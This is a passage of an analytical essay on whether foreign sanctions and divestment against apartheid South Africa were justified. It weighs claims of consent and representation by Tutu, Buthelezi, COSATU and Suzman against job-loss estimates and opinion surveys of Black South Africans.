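1. If outsiders impose a loss on people for those people's own good, the people can fairly complain that nobody obtained their agreement.
2. People who have agreed to a loss have no such complaint.
3. Through the appeals, Black South Africans agreed to the losses that economic pressure would bring.
4. Therefore Black South Africans could not complain that outsiders imposed those losses without their agreement.

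If the premises are true, the argument refutes the complaints that outsiders had no standing to choose for Black South Africans and that Black South Africans did not want the pressure. It has no bearing on the prediction that they would lose jobs.

The third premise is the doubtful one. In the block of flats, a tenant who uses a wheelchair lives on the sixth floor and did not come to the meeting. Her neighbours can give up their own use of the lift, but not hers. Tutu and Biko were in the neighbours' position. Tutu was a bishop, and Biko was working for a study project on Christianity and apartheid when the American political scientist Gail Gerhart recorded her *Interview with Steve Biko* in October 1972, so neither could be laid off by a company like Ford. Each of them said "we" on behalf of millions of people who had not appointed him. Campaigners abroad also presented one man's appeal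 as the people's. In the early 1960s the Anti-Apartheid Movement printed an appeal by Lutuli on a leaflet for a London meeting, under the heading *The South African People Renew Their Appeal to Britain*.

Some of the workers who stood to lose wages wanted more foreign investment. An American assessment printed in the magazine Southern Africa in April 1978 found this view among older Black workers, who often supported several people on very little money. If such a worker lost his job because his employer left, Biko's willingness to accept hardship would not justify that loss to him. If his union had sent a delegate to COSATU, that delegate's vote would be a better justification.

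The philosopher Joy Gordon's work on sanctions suggests a reason for this gap. In *A Peaceful Silent Deadly Remedy* (1999), she argued that sanctions effectively target the most vulnerable and least political parts of society. If so, the people harmed most are the least likely to join a union, sign an appeal or attend a congress, and the consent comes from people who are organised. She also compared sanctions with siege, concluding in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine* that both intend harm to civilians and that sanctions therefore cannot be justified as a tool of warfare.

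Gordon was writing after the Security Council had imposed a near-total embargo on Iraq, an autocracy whose people could not freely ask for sanctions or refuse them. Her comparison of sanctions to a siege fits South Africa less well, since many of the people affected there were asking for sanctions. An article on E-International Relations cites Gordon herself for the point that South Africans actively supported sanctions, though not unanimously. *More Ethical than Not* (1999), a reply in the journal that published Gordon's article, blamed the failures of sanctions on poor design and implementation and denied that sanctions are categorically unethical.

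Her argument is also about governments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* sets aside boycotts by consumers, companies and religious organisations because they raise distinct ethical concerns. A pension fund that sells its shares in Ford does not block food imports. But Gordon's observation about who suffers can still apply if the sale contributes to a factory closure and the first people to lose their jobs are labourers with no savings.

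The American Catholic bishops gave consent a smaller role. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops, which had itself adopted a policy of divestment over South Africa, offered tentative criteria for comprehensive sanctions in *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* (November 1993). The bishops thought that governments should consider such sanctions only against aggression or grave and continuing injustice, after trying milder measures, and with clear conditions for lifting them. The harm should be proportionate to the good they were likely to do. Consent by "substantial portions of the affected population" was morally relevant and might ease concern about the suffering sanctions caused, but it did not remove the need for humanitarian exemptions.

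The bishops did not say how large a portion is substantial. Campaigners could still defend their version of the third premise, because it does not require everybody to have agreed, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Widespread consent makes the outsiders' action easier to justify, but a worker who never agreed and lost his job still has a complaint. He may not have been entitled to stop his employer from leaving, but he could reasonably expect notice and severance pay. COSATU's demand that departing companies negotiate with it would have partly met that claim.

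If outsiders had needed the consent of everyone who might suffer from their choice, they could not have justified either leaving South Africa or staying. Foreign companies helped to sustain the government, and the children its police shot at had not consented to that.

The person who consents also sets limits on that consent. Tutu said that Black people would accept additional suffering if it was to end the system. A miner who lost his job to a sanction that achieved nothing would have suffered on terms Tutu had not accepted on his behalf. Consent can also go out of date. Biko's was more than eight years old when Dellums quoted it, and Biko had died and could not withdraw it.

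### Testimony

Because Tutu's consent depended on whether sanctions would work, outsiders needed evidence that they would. The appeals supplied some.

1. People who live under a system and organise against it know things about it that outsiders do not.
2. Many such people, in organisations that often disagreed with one another, reported that foreign economic pressure helped or would help.
3. They had reason to be careful, because they or people close to them would pay for a mistake.
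4. Therefore outsiders had good reason to believe that the pressure would help.

This is relevant to the complaint that divestment would hurt Black South Africans. Most of the callers admitted that people would lose jobs, but testified that the gains would outweigh the losses. Their testimony is also some evidence of what Black South Africans wanted. It does not answer the complaint about standing, because the callers could be right about the result without having the consent of everyone who would bear the losses. In the same way, the tenants may be right that the landlord will give way even though the woman on the sixth floor has not agreed to do without the lift.

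Testimony is most useful when the witness could observe what it describes. The unions in FOSATU dealt with employers, so when the federation praised the effect of disinvestment pressure in 1984, it probably knew how managers had behaved. Living under apartheid gave no such advantage in predicting the cabinet's next budget. Yet *Sanctions Are the Price of Freedom*, a Los Angeles Times commentary, predicted that full sanctions would force the government to reconsider the 13 per cent of its budget that went to the military and the 14 per cent that went to schemes such as the homelands. It cited the March budget speech of the finance minister, Barend du Plessis, which an American economist could also have read, as evidence that the limited sanctions of 1986 were already working. Du Plessis had indicated in the speech that sanctions were hurting the economy.

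The writer also believed that publishing the commentary could bring a ten-year jail sentence. Few people would run that risk for a claim they didn't believe, so it is good evidence of sincerity, though not of accuracy. The commentary ended with a warning that the only alternative to comprehensive sanctions was all-out war. Congress never passed those sanctions, and eighteen months later the South African government released Mandela and lifted the ban on the ANC. A senator who had taken the warning literally would have been misled, although it may have been more rhetoric than forecast, and the sanctions already in place may have helped to prove it wrong.

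The witnesses also disagreed about events they had all lived through. The 1988 writer thought the 1986 sanctions were working, while COSATU's delegates had dismissed such selective measures as ineffective a year earlier. Both wanted comprehensive sanctions, so an outsider who looked only at their demands would have missed the disagreement. COSATU also revised its view of disinvestment in the nineteen months between its first and second congresses. Honest witnesses should revise their views, but a university that relied on the first congress when it sold its shares in 1986 was acting on testimony that the unions soon qualified.

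If living under apartheid qualified someone as a witness, it qualified Buthelezi, who opposed disinvestment. Outsiders could not count only the witnesses they agreed with. They had some reason to give extra weight to supporters of sanctions, who risked prison by speaking, but not enough to ignore opponents. The American bishops' practice was to consult the Church in the country concerned and let its judgement guide them. That gave them informants they trusted, though all from one institution.

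### Direction

In July 1968, Biko took part in an argument about who should decide how to respond to a segregation law. The mostly white National Union of South African Students was holding a conference in a white area, where Africans could stay for only 72 hours. When the time ran out, white students proposed that the Africans walk across the boundary and come back for another 72 hours. Biko and a few others wanted the Africans to stay and defy the law, with the white students lying down in front of the police vans. Biko told Gerhart that his group then objected to the white students taking part in the decision at all: "this decision should be ours, because we are the only people who are affected".

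Biko had won the Black students the right to choose for themselves. They met separately the next day and, after ten minutes, chose to walk across the boundary, as the white students had proposed.

The argument from direction applies the same idea to sanctions.

1. The people whom apartheid oppressed were entitled to decide how to fight it.
2. Outsiders who take their side should follow the strategy they choose.
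3. They chose to ask for economic pressure from abroad.
4. Therefore outsiders who took their side should have applied it.

Reading the appeals as instructions gives the fullest answer to the complaint that outsiders lacked standing, because outsiders who follow instructions have not chosen for anyone else. It does not show that divestment would spare jobs, since people can choose a strategy that hurts them. It also assumes that Black South Africans wanted outside pressure, which critics disputed.

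In *Behind the Boycott*, Rosalynde Ainslie, the magazine representative who had promoted the idea of a boycott in London, pointed out that Africans had already used boycotts against segregated shop counters in Northern Rhodesia and European beer in Tanganyika. She added that South Africans were making the boycott a main technique because most other methods were illegal or impossible. On this account, a London shopper who refused to buy South African oranges was joining a campaign whose methods Africans had already chosen.

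If the appeals directed outsiders to divest, opponents of divestment are also open to a version of their own charge of paternalism. The Reagan administration rejected Tutu's appeal of April 1986 on the day he made it, arguing that punitive sanctions would not promote change in South Africa. An official who refuses what people ask for because it would be bad for them puts his own view of their good above theirs. Strictly, this isn't paternalism, since he imposes no new burden, and a government may have its own reasons to refuse. But critics who appealed to Black South Africans' right to choose could not consistently disregard the choices COSATU's delegates had made.

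### Solidarity as deference

The philosopher Avery Kolers (2016), in *A Moral Theory of Solidarity*, defines solidarity as political action on others' terms and argues that deference to them overrides the individual's own conscience. He derives this from a duty to treat people equitably. Donahue (2018), reviewing the book, explains that under this theory outsiders must oppose the wrong done to the people whom a political conflict or structure treats worst. They must defer to those people's judgement about how the injustice works and how to fight it, and must share their fate if the injustice recurs. Outsiders may argue against a plan in private, but once the victims have settled on it they must comply, unless it would directly harm people who are even worse off.

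Kolers distrusts conscience because it is mainly about the agent's own integrity and lets people stop attending to unfamiliar facts. Divesters who followed him could answer Buthelezi's charge about "purity of conscience" by saying that they had set their consciences aside and were acting on a request. Kolers also holds that people in solidarity first take a side and only afterwards decide whether they endorse its methods, and Tutu put the matter to Reagan in much the same order.

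Most divesters did less than the theory requires of outsiders. A university that sold its shares risked some of its investment returns, which falls well short of sharing the fate of a laid-off car worker. The Dunnes shop workers in Ireland came closer because they put their own jobs at risk.

Kolers's exception for people who are worse off means that outsiders still have to consider harm. COSATU's members had wages, while many people in the homelands had none. If comprehensive sanctions would have directly harmed those people, outsiders could have refused COSATU's request without breaching their duty. To know whether sanctions would have done so, outsiders would have needed the kind of economic forecast that deference was meant to make unnecessary.

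Donahue asks why someone could not accept the victims' diagnosis of an injustice without accepting their remedy. This is a good question to ask about South Africa, because Black South Africans plainly knew better than an American trustee what the pass laws did to a family, but it is less obvious that they knew better how Ford's board would react to a sale of shares. Donahue also points out that Kolers says little about what to do when a call conflicts with the demands of other authorities, such as a person's state, church or employer. University trustees faced this conflict because they also had obligations to pensioners.

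The hardest case for direction is disagreement among leaders. FOSATU, Tutu and COSATU had asked for different kinds of pressure, and Buthelezi opposed disinvestment altogether. Kolers's rule identifies the people to whom outsiders should defer, but those people were 21 million Africans who could not make a joint appeal. An outsider had to choose which leaders to follow, and deference could not settle the choice, because each leader would have recommended a different strategy. The outsider could have followed the leader with the most members, or done only what several leaders agreed on. FOSATU, COSATU and Tutu all wanted some pressure to continue, so someone who trusted them could keep it up while they argued about its form. Either way, the outsider was exercising judgement, and a critic could ask what entitled him to do so.

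Some philosophers reject one-sided deference even where leaders agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy*, Andrea Sangiovanni argues that such deference undermines the equality central to solidarity and makes solidarity hard to distinguish from charity or humanitarian aid. If he is right, outsiders and South Africans should have worked out the strategy together. The British boycott of 1960 was closer to this than to deference, since Lutuli endorsed a plan that van Rensburg had proposed. Lutuli gave consent and testimony, but most of the direction came from London.

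### Permission and duty

The sponsors wrote to the Spectator that British people "must now respond". *Apartheid Tests the Soul of the Just*, another commentary from South Africa, published in the Los Angeles Times in October 1987, claimed that Christians and non-Christians everywhere were "conscience-bound" to respond to the call. Both claimed that outsiders had a duty to respond. The tenants' consent and their report about the landlord permit the maintenance firm to stop work, but they don't oblige it to. The firm would have a duty to stop only if it had some further reason to do what the tenants tell it.

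Trustees accused of paternalism needed to show only that selling the shares was permissible even though it might harm Black workers, not that they had a duty to sell. Consent from a substantial part of the population and credible testimony that pressure would work would give them most of what they needed to show this, even if they had ignored the callers' instructions about timing and method. A student who told the trustees that they were obliged to sell because South Africans had called for it was making a stronger claim, and had to explain why the trustees should obey Tutu or COSATU rather than Buthelezi.

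## The view that the callers did not speak for Black South Africans

Trustees told to obey Tutu could ask why they should not obey Mangosuthu Buthelezi instead. Buthelezi told foreign governments that Black South Africans wanted more investment, and his admirers abroad credited him with millions of followers. Helen Suzman, the best-known white opponent of apartheid in Parliament, also opposed sanctions, as did Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister. All of them thought the callers were sacrificing other people's jobs.

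### The rally at Umlazi

In the late 1980s more than 50,000 people filled a stadium at Umlazi, near Durban, for a prayer meeting of Inkatha, the mainly Zulu political movement led by Buthelezi. South African History Online's *Call to Archbishop Tutu*, an article from a magazine sympathetic to Inkatha, reports that Buthelezi named Tutu, Allan Boesak, Elijah Barayi of COSATU and Frank Chikane of the South African Council of Churches, and asked the crowd whether these men represented them. The crowd shouted that they did not. The meeting resolved to reject Tutu's appeal for sanctions and called on him to consult Black people before speaking for them. It also asked church leaders to consult their members in congregations, parishes and synods.

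Buthelezi's best argument was a response to Tutu's claim that Black people would accept more suffering in order to be free. He said that would be an entirely different matter if freedom were coming immediately, but that they would suffer for years without achieving it. Tutu had justified the suffering only as a means of ending apartheid, so a worker who doubted that sanctions would end it had no reason to give up his wages. Buthelezi's forecast proved too gloomy, since the government released Mandela in February 1990 and South Africans of all races voted in 1994, but nobody in the stadium could have known that.

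He also said that the people who called loudest for disinvestment were committed to violence. The ANC did have an armed wing. But Tutu regarded sanctions as the last non-violent means available, according to South African History Online's *Archbishop Desmond Tutu*, an article hostile to him.

The rally was weak evidence of opinion. Buthelezi asked questions like "Am I right?" and the crowd roared, so anyone who disagreed could hardly be heard. Barayi's rally for COSATU was no better a test, but COSATU's delegates had also voted on a written resolution. Still, the demand that Tutu consult people was fair, whoever made it. Tutu admitted that he had no mandate from the Anglican Church in South Africa to speak on sanctions, and said he was speaking in a private capacity.

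### Counting Buthelezi's followers

Foreign politicians tended to measure Buthelezi's following by the size of the Zulu population. In the Congressional Record (1986) for 14 August, Senator Steve Symms of Idaho told the Senate that Buthelezi led more than 5 million Zulus. The same issue reprints a *Washington Times* interview that put the number at 6 million. Thatcher said 7 million. Reagan (1986) called him "the leader of all the Zulus" in a letter to a supporter.

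These figures included children, as well as adults who belonged to rival movements. Albert Lutuli, who signed the 1959 boycott appeal, was a Zulu. Counting all Zulus as followers of the KwaZulu government also meant accepting the reasoning behind the homelands.

Inkatha's membership is a better measure. The *Washington Times* reported 1.3 million paid-up members, nearly three times as many as COSATU had at its launch. But the KwaZulu government ran schools, clinics and a police force, so people who lived under it had reasons to join Inkatha that were unrelated to foreign investment.

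Symms also quoted other opponents of disinvestment, including Lucy Mvubelo, the president of a large Black clothing workers' union, so Black trade unionists did not all agree with COSATU. He almost certainly listed John Nkadimeng as an opponent by mistake, since Nkadimeng was general secretary of the South African Congress of Trade Unions, the ANC's ally in exile, which campaigned for sanctions.

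### Pretoria's money

Buthelezi headed a homeland government that Pretoria had created and largely financed, but he was not simply Pretoria's agent. He refused the independence it offered KwaZulu, and he told the *Washington Times* that he would not join President P. W. Botha's constitutional council while Mandela was in prison.

In July 1991 the Weekly Mail published leaked documents showing that the security police had secretly paid for Inkatha rallies. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that in March 1990 a Major Botha had asked his superiors for 120,000 rand, about $43,000, to help Inkatha draw a big crowd and show that Buthelezi had a strong base. Botha mentioned that Buthelezi planned to speak against sanctions. He also argued that Inkatha was losing support and that Buthelezi might otherwise have to join forces with the ANC, according to the Weekly Mail. A police spokesman told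 reporters that Buthelezi had received the money because he opposed sanctions, Time reported. President F. W. de Klerk defended the secret funding on similar grounds in a televised address. The Los Angeles Times editorial *South Africa’s Credibility Is at Stake* called the address an attempt to "defend the indefensible". Buthelezi denied knowing about the payments. According to a police memo, however, he "could not say thank you enough" when officers showed him the bank receipt (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

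The police had also paid for a trade union. At Umlazi, Buthelezi said that Black workers had rejected COSATU's support for sanctions and formed the United Workers' Union of South Africa (UWUSA). The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that Inkatha had launched UWUSA in May 1986 with considerable covert funding from the police's Security Branch. Adriaan Vlok, the minister of law and order, admitted that the police had given UWUSA 1.5 million rand, according to South African History Online's *UWUSA, INKATHA and Security Police cash*. The union's first two general secretaries had both sat in the KwaZulu legislature. In June 1986, UWUSA members killed eleven miners from a COSATU union at the Hlobane colliery.

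Buthelezi had long opposed sanctions, so he probably meant what he said, and many of his followers probably agreed with him. But outsiders could not treat the size of Inkatha's crowds, or the existence of UWUSA, as independent evidence of what Black workers wanted. The police had paid for both to convince foreigners that Black workers opposed sanctions.

### Helen Suzman's case

Suzman was harder to dismiss because from 1961 to 1974 she was the only member of Parliament elected to oppose apartheid. In an August 1986 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, which senators had printed in the Congressional Record, she said she would back sanctions "to the hilt" if she thought they would bring the government down quickly. She expected them to lead to a siege economy and more repression instead. She recalled that a British prime minister had predicted white rule in Rhodesia would end in weeks,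 but ending it had taken 15 years and 30,000 deaths.

Suzman thought Black South Africans would gain power as the economy grew. Employers would need more skilled Black workers, who could then strike for political as well as industrial demands. Their wages also made consumer boycotts possible, and boycotts had already brought many white-owned shops in the eastern Cape close to bankruptcy. People without jobs can't strike or withhold their spending. South African History Online's *A Wrecked Economy Won't End Apartheid* summarises a later article in which she called it senseless to blunt the only weapon Black people had.

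If she was right, sanctions would weaken the movement they were supposed to help. But COSATU's unions, which organised many of the strikes she had in mind and knew how layoffs affected them, still asked for more pressure. The unions probably considered this effect, though they may have misjudged it.

She acknowledged that many Black South Africans said they approved of sanctions, and sorted them into four groups:

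- people without jobs, who had nothing to lose
- people in sheltered jobs, who would lose nothing
- people who wanted everyone to lose everything
- people who believed that the government would crack at the first or second sign of sanctions.

Tutu had a sheltered job. COSATU's delegates do not fit easily into any of these groups. They had jobs to lose, complained of the unemployment that selective sanctions had caused, and still asked for comprehensive sanctions. People without jobs probably had something to lose too, because many lived on a relative's wages.

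Suzman conceded some points to the other side. She attributed the reforms of 1986, including the abolition of the pass laws, to pressure from inside and outside the country. After Congress passed its sanctions, she told reporters that they might do some psychological good, since nobody likes to be a pariah. She also disagreed with Reagan's view that Black people would suffer more than whites, saying that everybody would suffer (Los Angeles Times, *Sanctions May Cause Chaos, Apartheid Foe Says*). White voters had elected her, so she had no mandate from Black South Africans either, though she didn't need one to forecast what sanctions would do.

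### Reagan and Thatcher on jobs

In a speech on 22 July 1986, Reagan said that most of the workers who would lose their jobs through sanctions would be Black (Reagan Library, 1986). He quoted the novelist Alan Paton, who opposed disinvestment because the Gospels taught him to feed the hungry and he would not help to make any Black person suffer. Paton was refusing to take part in a harm, and he could have refused even if every worker had agreed to the loss, so he was not making the paternalism objection.

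Reagan also raised the position of people outside South Africa. By his figures, its mines employed 192,000 workers from Lesotho, Mozambique, Botswana and Swaziland. In the message explaining his veto that autumn, which the online library Avoice reproduces, he cited an estimate that over five million people outside the country depended on migrants' wages. This was a serious problem for anyone relying on the appeals, because Tutu was not speaking for the children of miners in Lesotho when he said "we".

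The governments of neighbouring states disagreed about sanctions. Symms told the Senate that Swaziland's government had publicly opposed them, while leaders of several other neighbouring states had said they would accept the cost. He allowed that these leaders might be sincere but still accused them of "stupidity and recklessness". Yet in the same speech he had urged senators to listen to Black South African opponents of disinvestment because they knew the situation better than Americans did.

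Reagan was also selective about which Black leaders he cited. In August 1986 he called the ANC "the one group" in South Africa that favoured sanctions, and said that Buthelezi and other Black leaders had told him so (Los Angeles Times, *Reagan Supports Western Effort to Help South Africa*). Tutu had called for sanctions four months earlier, and COSATU's delegates had voted for international pressure before that.

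Thatcher objected most strongly to who was making the decision. In July 1986 she told the journalist Hugo Young that she saw nothing moral in people with good salaries and inflation-proof pensions putting hundreds of thousands of Black people out of work (Thatcher, 1986, *Interview for The Guardian*). This was a fair challenge to campaigners in Britain, though she was as comfortable as they were. When Young asked about the Black leaders who wanted sanctions, she replied that Buthelezi had told her many Black South Africans did not. Young said that Tutu, Mandela and the ANC also represented a great many people, but she rejected their view because she could not understand how they could ask for their own people to go hungry. She thus accepted Buthelezi's account of what Black people wanted but rejected Tutu's because she disagreed with him.

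Thatcher helped the case for divestment when she admitted that South Africa's failure to repay some of its debts on time had probably done as much as anything to persuade its leaders to move faster. That crisis came after private banks refused to renew loans in 1985. Her main claim, that general sanctions by governments do not work, did not cover banks and shareholders, whom the divestment campaign was trying to influence.

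### How many jobs

Opponents of sanctions seldom explained where their job figures came from. Thatcher told Young that a ban on fruit and vegetables would put 95,000 Black people out of work. In another interview, held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, she said sanctions would throw "millions" out of work and into starvation. The Heritage Foundation's *South Africa Sanctions* predicted that millions of Black people would lose their livelihoods, a figure that could include workers' families.

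John Kane-Berman of the South African Institute of Race Relations warned that sanctions could put another 2 million people out of work by 2000, bringing the total to 10 million, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Black Jobs Equal Black Progress*. Suzman had used similar numbers in a 1987 article, quoted in a book in the Dutch digital library DBNL. She estimated that nearly 8 million people would be unemployed by 2000 without sanctions and almost 10 million with them, so by these estimates most of the 10 million would have been out of work anyway.

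Not every forecaster expected mines to close quickly. Shana (1987), in *The effects of trade sanctions and disinvestment by foreign countries*, thought South Africa could get round even a total ban on its mineral exports. Earnings from precious metals would probably rise at first, then the industries would decline gradually as buyers found substitutes and other suppliers.

In 1988 Buthelezi told West German politicians that 210,000 Black people had already lost their jobs because of sanctions. Counting up to 12 family members per worker, he said 2.5 million people had been harmed. That total is an upper limit because it assumes 12 family members for every worker, and the article that reported his speech did not explain how he arrived at the 210,000.

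In November 1989, Trust Bank, a South African bank, published results from a model that compared the economy with what it might have been without sanctions and disinvestment, including knock-on effects from lost foreign exchange and lower production. Employment was about 500,000 lower than it could have been, according to *The real cost of sanctions*, an article on South African History Online from a magazine published by Buthelezi's department. The article announced that half a million jobs had already been lost to sanctions. But Chris van Wyk, the head of the bank's parent company, explained that slower growth had kept employers from creating most of these jobs, so few of the 500,000 were layoffs.

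Estimates like this depend heavily on how much of the damage the economists attribute to sanctions. Lenders and companies also left because they feared unrest and a weak economy, and some would have left without any campaign. If the model counted all of these departures as effects of sanctions, its figure is too high. The bank also had an interest in ending sanctions. Van Wyk predicted another million unemployed if sanctions lasted through the 1990s, but most ended by 1993, so his prediction was never tested.

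Companies' departures from South Africa probably caused fewer immediate layoffs than the forecasts implied. The Investor Responsibility Research Center, an American research group, studied 114 American firms that had left since the start of 1986 and found that three-fifths had sold their operations there, according to a magazine article on South African History Online. Labour practices changed little under the new South African owners, though unions generally rated American employers higher.

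For some workers, however, the loss was immediate. A British-owned pineapple cannery near East London closed in 1989, putting more than 1,100 Black people out of work. *The real cost of sanctions* blamed the closure on the American sanctions of 1986 and on British retailers that had cancelled contracts under pressure from the Anti-Apartheid Movement. Evalina Diko, who had worked there for 22 years and supported five relatives, said that people "dreaming of sanctions" were going to make them starve.

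### What makes an unelected speaker legitimate

Tutu's lack of a mandate did not mean that Buthelezi had one. Africans could not stand for Parliament, so if only elections could give someone the right to speak for Black South Africans, nobody had that right. Several theorists have looked for standards other than election.

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that people can accept or reject. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is the maker's picture of a referent. When Tutu spoke in San Diego, he was both the maker and the subject, and his Californian listeners were the audience. The referent was the Black population of South Africa, and the object was his picture of them as people ready to suffer more for freedom. Buthelezi described the same population as breadwinners who wanted more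 jobs. Saward considers such a claim provisionally legitimate if the people it concerns accept it under conditions in which they can hear rival claims and reject it. South Africans could not do this freely while supporters of sanctions risked prison for speaking.

In *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012), Laura Montanaro argues that unelected speakers can serve democracy by giving a political presence to people affected by a decision they have no vote on. She asks who can authorise these speakers and hold them to account. A charity, for example, may have to please its donors more than the villagers it speaks for. Buthelezi depended on Pretoria for his government's budget, and the exiled ANC depended on the Soviet Union for arms. COSATU depended on subscriptions from its members, who also stood to lose their jobs under sanctions.

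The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues in *Speaking for Others* (2024) that someone becomes an informal political representative when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, even if the group never chose them and they never wanted the role. Reagan treated Buthelezi this way, and American students did the same with Tutu. At Umlazi, Buthelezi complained about foreigners "feting celebrity spokesmen who have no constituencies", though he also benefited from being treated as a spokesman. Salkin holds that such representatives gain power over the group and therefore have duties to it, including consulting its members and listening to their criticism. Her view implies that Tutu could keep speaking without a mandate, but that the rally was right to ask him to consult.

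The philosopher Linda Alcoff, in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), warns that privileged people who speak for others can reinforce the hierarchy they mean to oppose. She does not conclude that everyone should speak only for themselves, because keeping quiet has effects too. She says speakers should ask why they want to speak, how their social position affects what listeners hear, whether they are accountable for what they say, and what effects their words are likely to have. Suzman wrote as an opponent of apartheid, but Symms and other senators used her words against a sanctions bill. This does not make her forecast wrong, but she had to consider how such people would use it.

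### Four tests of a speaker

These theories suggest asking whether the group authorised the speaker, whether the speaker answers to the group, and whether its members accept the speaker. Thatcher's remark about pensions and Kolers's demand that people in solidarity share a fate suggest also asking whether the speaker shares the hardship.

| Speaker | Authorised? | Answerable? | Sharing the cost? | Accepted by the group? |
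|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | Partly: its members chose its leaders, but after 1960 it could hold conferences only abroad | Weakly: belonging to it was a crime in South Africa until 1990 | Its leaders faced prison and exile, but few had factory jobs to lose | Widely, judging by the 1994 election |
| Tutu | No: he spoke in a private capacity | Weakly: people could criticise him but not replace him | He risked prison but not his livelihood | Disputed |
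| COSATU | Yes, by its members | Yes: its delegates could change its policy and did | Yes, for layoffs | By its members; unclear beyond them |
| Buthelezi | Partly: by Inkatha and the KwaZulu assembly | Partly: his government also depended on Pretoria | He had no vote for Parliament either, but no factory job to lose | Mainly in one region |

Evidence of acceptance came only in April 1994, when the ANC won about 63 per cent of the national vote and Inkatha about 10.5 per cent. Inkatha also won roughly half the vote in KwaZulu-Natal, after a disputed count. Its two million votes nationally showed that Buthelezi had far more support than the barely 2 per cent of Black South Africans estimated in an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1991). But voters of all races were choosing a government, and the economic sanctions were over, so we cannot tell from the result how many of the ANC's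 voters had wanted their employers to leave in 1986.

COSATU does best on the tests, but it could speak only for its members. If Trust Bank was right that sanctions mainly prevented new jobs, much of the harm fell on young people who had never had a job. Suzman said that 500,000 young Black people joined the labour force every year. Those who would have found work in a growing economy had no vote at a COSATU congress and probably never knew which jobs they had missed.

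How much a speaker's failings matter depends on what outsiders wanted from him. If they wanted consent to job losses, they needed someone the workers had authorised. Tutu could not give that consent for Evalina Diko, and COSATU could give it only for its own members. If they wanted direction, they also needed someone the group could correct, as COSATU's members could correct their leaders. If they wanted evidence, the speaker needed no mandate, and Tutu had risked prison to give his. Opponents of sanctions could reject his claim to consent on others' behalf, but they still had to explain why he was wrong about what pressure would achieve.

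## What surveys of Black South Africans found, and why they disagreed

Outsiders who doubted both Tutu and Buthelezi could turn to opinion surveys, which did not rely on one person speaking for others. Between 1984 and 1989, researchers questioned thousands of Black South Africans about economic pressure. In one survey only 9 per cent wanted American companies to leave, while in another, about a year later, 77 per cent favoured sanctions that included the withdrawal of foreign investment. Part of that gap probably reflects a real change of opinion, but much of the rest comes from differences in the questions and in the people interviewed.

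### Factory workers in 1984

In *Black workers attitudes* (1985), the sociologist Lawrence Schlemmer reported a 1984 survey of 451 Black production workers in Port Elizabeth and the Transvaal, the province that contained Johannesburg and Pretoria. He thought disinvestment was too complex for workers to discuss much, so his interviewers explained it in simple language before asking about it in several ways.

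One question described two men. Samuel wanted people, banks and companies overseas to stop buying South African goods and stop paying for factories there, to frighten the government into getting rid of apartheid. Joseph wanted them to carry on, because this made jobs for everyone in South Africa. A quarter of the workers agreed with Samuel and three quarters with Joseph.

At another point the interviewers said that groups in America and England were urging banks and other organisations not to put money into South African factories. This time 26 per cent of the workers called the campaign a good thing and 74 per cent a bad thing. Their answers to a similar question about trade sanctions split in the same proportions.

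A further question offered three policies for American companies.

- 59 per cent wanted the companies to build as many factories, and make as many jobs for Black people, as they could.
- 32 per cent wanted them to run factories only if they could pay high wages, give good pensions and help with housing, even if they made fewer jobs.
- 9 per cent did not want them to run factories in South Africa at all, because they made the government stronger.

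A separate team put the same questions to 100 workers in Durban and found 28, 28 and 7 per cent support for the disinvestment position. The habits of one group of interviewers are therefore unlikely to explain the results. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because in a random sample of 451 people, a figure of 25 per cent is usually within about four points of the true value.

Reed, the *Inqaba* writer, blamed the wording, complaining that Schlemmer had made workers choose between more jobs and "merely frightening the government". That complaint leaves out the end of Samuel's sentence, in which the frightened government gives up apartheid. Schlemmer thought this ending gave workers a strong incentive to agree with Samuel, since Black people had great and often unrealistic faith in the power of Western countries over Pretoria. Still, Reed had a point, because workers had seen foreign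 factories create jobs but had never seen a boycott end apartheid.

The question about campaigners in America and England is harder for Reed to explain away, because it mentioned neither jobs nor apartheid and 74 per cent were still opposed. When the interviewers asked them why, 54 per cent said there would be fewer jobs and 41 per cent said it would harm Black people. If they had already heard about Joseph, they may have been thinking of him. But people who live on a factory wage would probably think of jobs without being reminded.

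The 9 per cent figure is less reliable because the other two policies each offered workers something. The only argument given for withdrawal was that American factories strengthened the government, with no suggestion that apartheid would end if the companies left.

The workers who supported disinvestment often wanted less than complete withdrawal. When asked why they supported it, 39 per cent said it would encourage better wages and conditions, the most common reason. FOSATU took much the same view in June 1984, when it endorsed the pressure on companies without asking them to leave. But even elected union leaders could favour more pressure than their members did. The trade unionists in Schlemmer's sample were no more likely than other workers to support disinvestment, and only 13 per cent of them wanted complete withdrawal.

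### The swing in 1985

A year later the polling firm Markinor, Gallup's South African affiliate, surveyed urban Black opinion for the London *Sunday Times*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Blacks Give U.S. Firms Low Mark on Apartheid*, 77 per cent favoured economic sanctions, including the withdrawal of foreign investment. Nearly half of those surveyed expected to lose their jobs or suffer in some other way.

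The newspaper reported that Black people supported sanctions even if they would suffer, which is true of some of them. If 77 per cent favoured sanctions and just under half expected to suffer, at least about a quarter of the sample must have done both. The true share could be much higher, but these two figures are not enough to calculate it.

Schlemmer accepted that opinion had shifted and attributed this to a year of sustained unrest and a growing belief among urban Black people that any hardship would be temporary, and probably minor compared with what they would gain from liberation. His explanation is somewhat credible because the new poll undercut the use that opponents of sanctions were making of his own. But Markinor questioned urban Black people in general, while Schlemmer had questioned factory workers, and it probably did not use his wording. Nobody can therefore say how much of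 the rise from 25 to 77 per cent came from people changing their minds.

Many later surveys did not find majorities for sanctions, which suggests that opinion had not shifted permanently. A 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times said that Schlemmer had carried out 14 studies in 1986 and 1987 and that Black people favoured sanctions in only two of them. *Listening to the silent majority* reports that an early 1989 poll for the London newspaper *The Independent* and the television company ITN found 57.7 per cent of Black people against sanctions in any form and 37 per cent in favour. Both accounts come from opponents of sanctions, who had no reason to mention polls with the opposite result.

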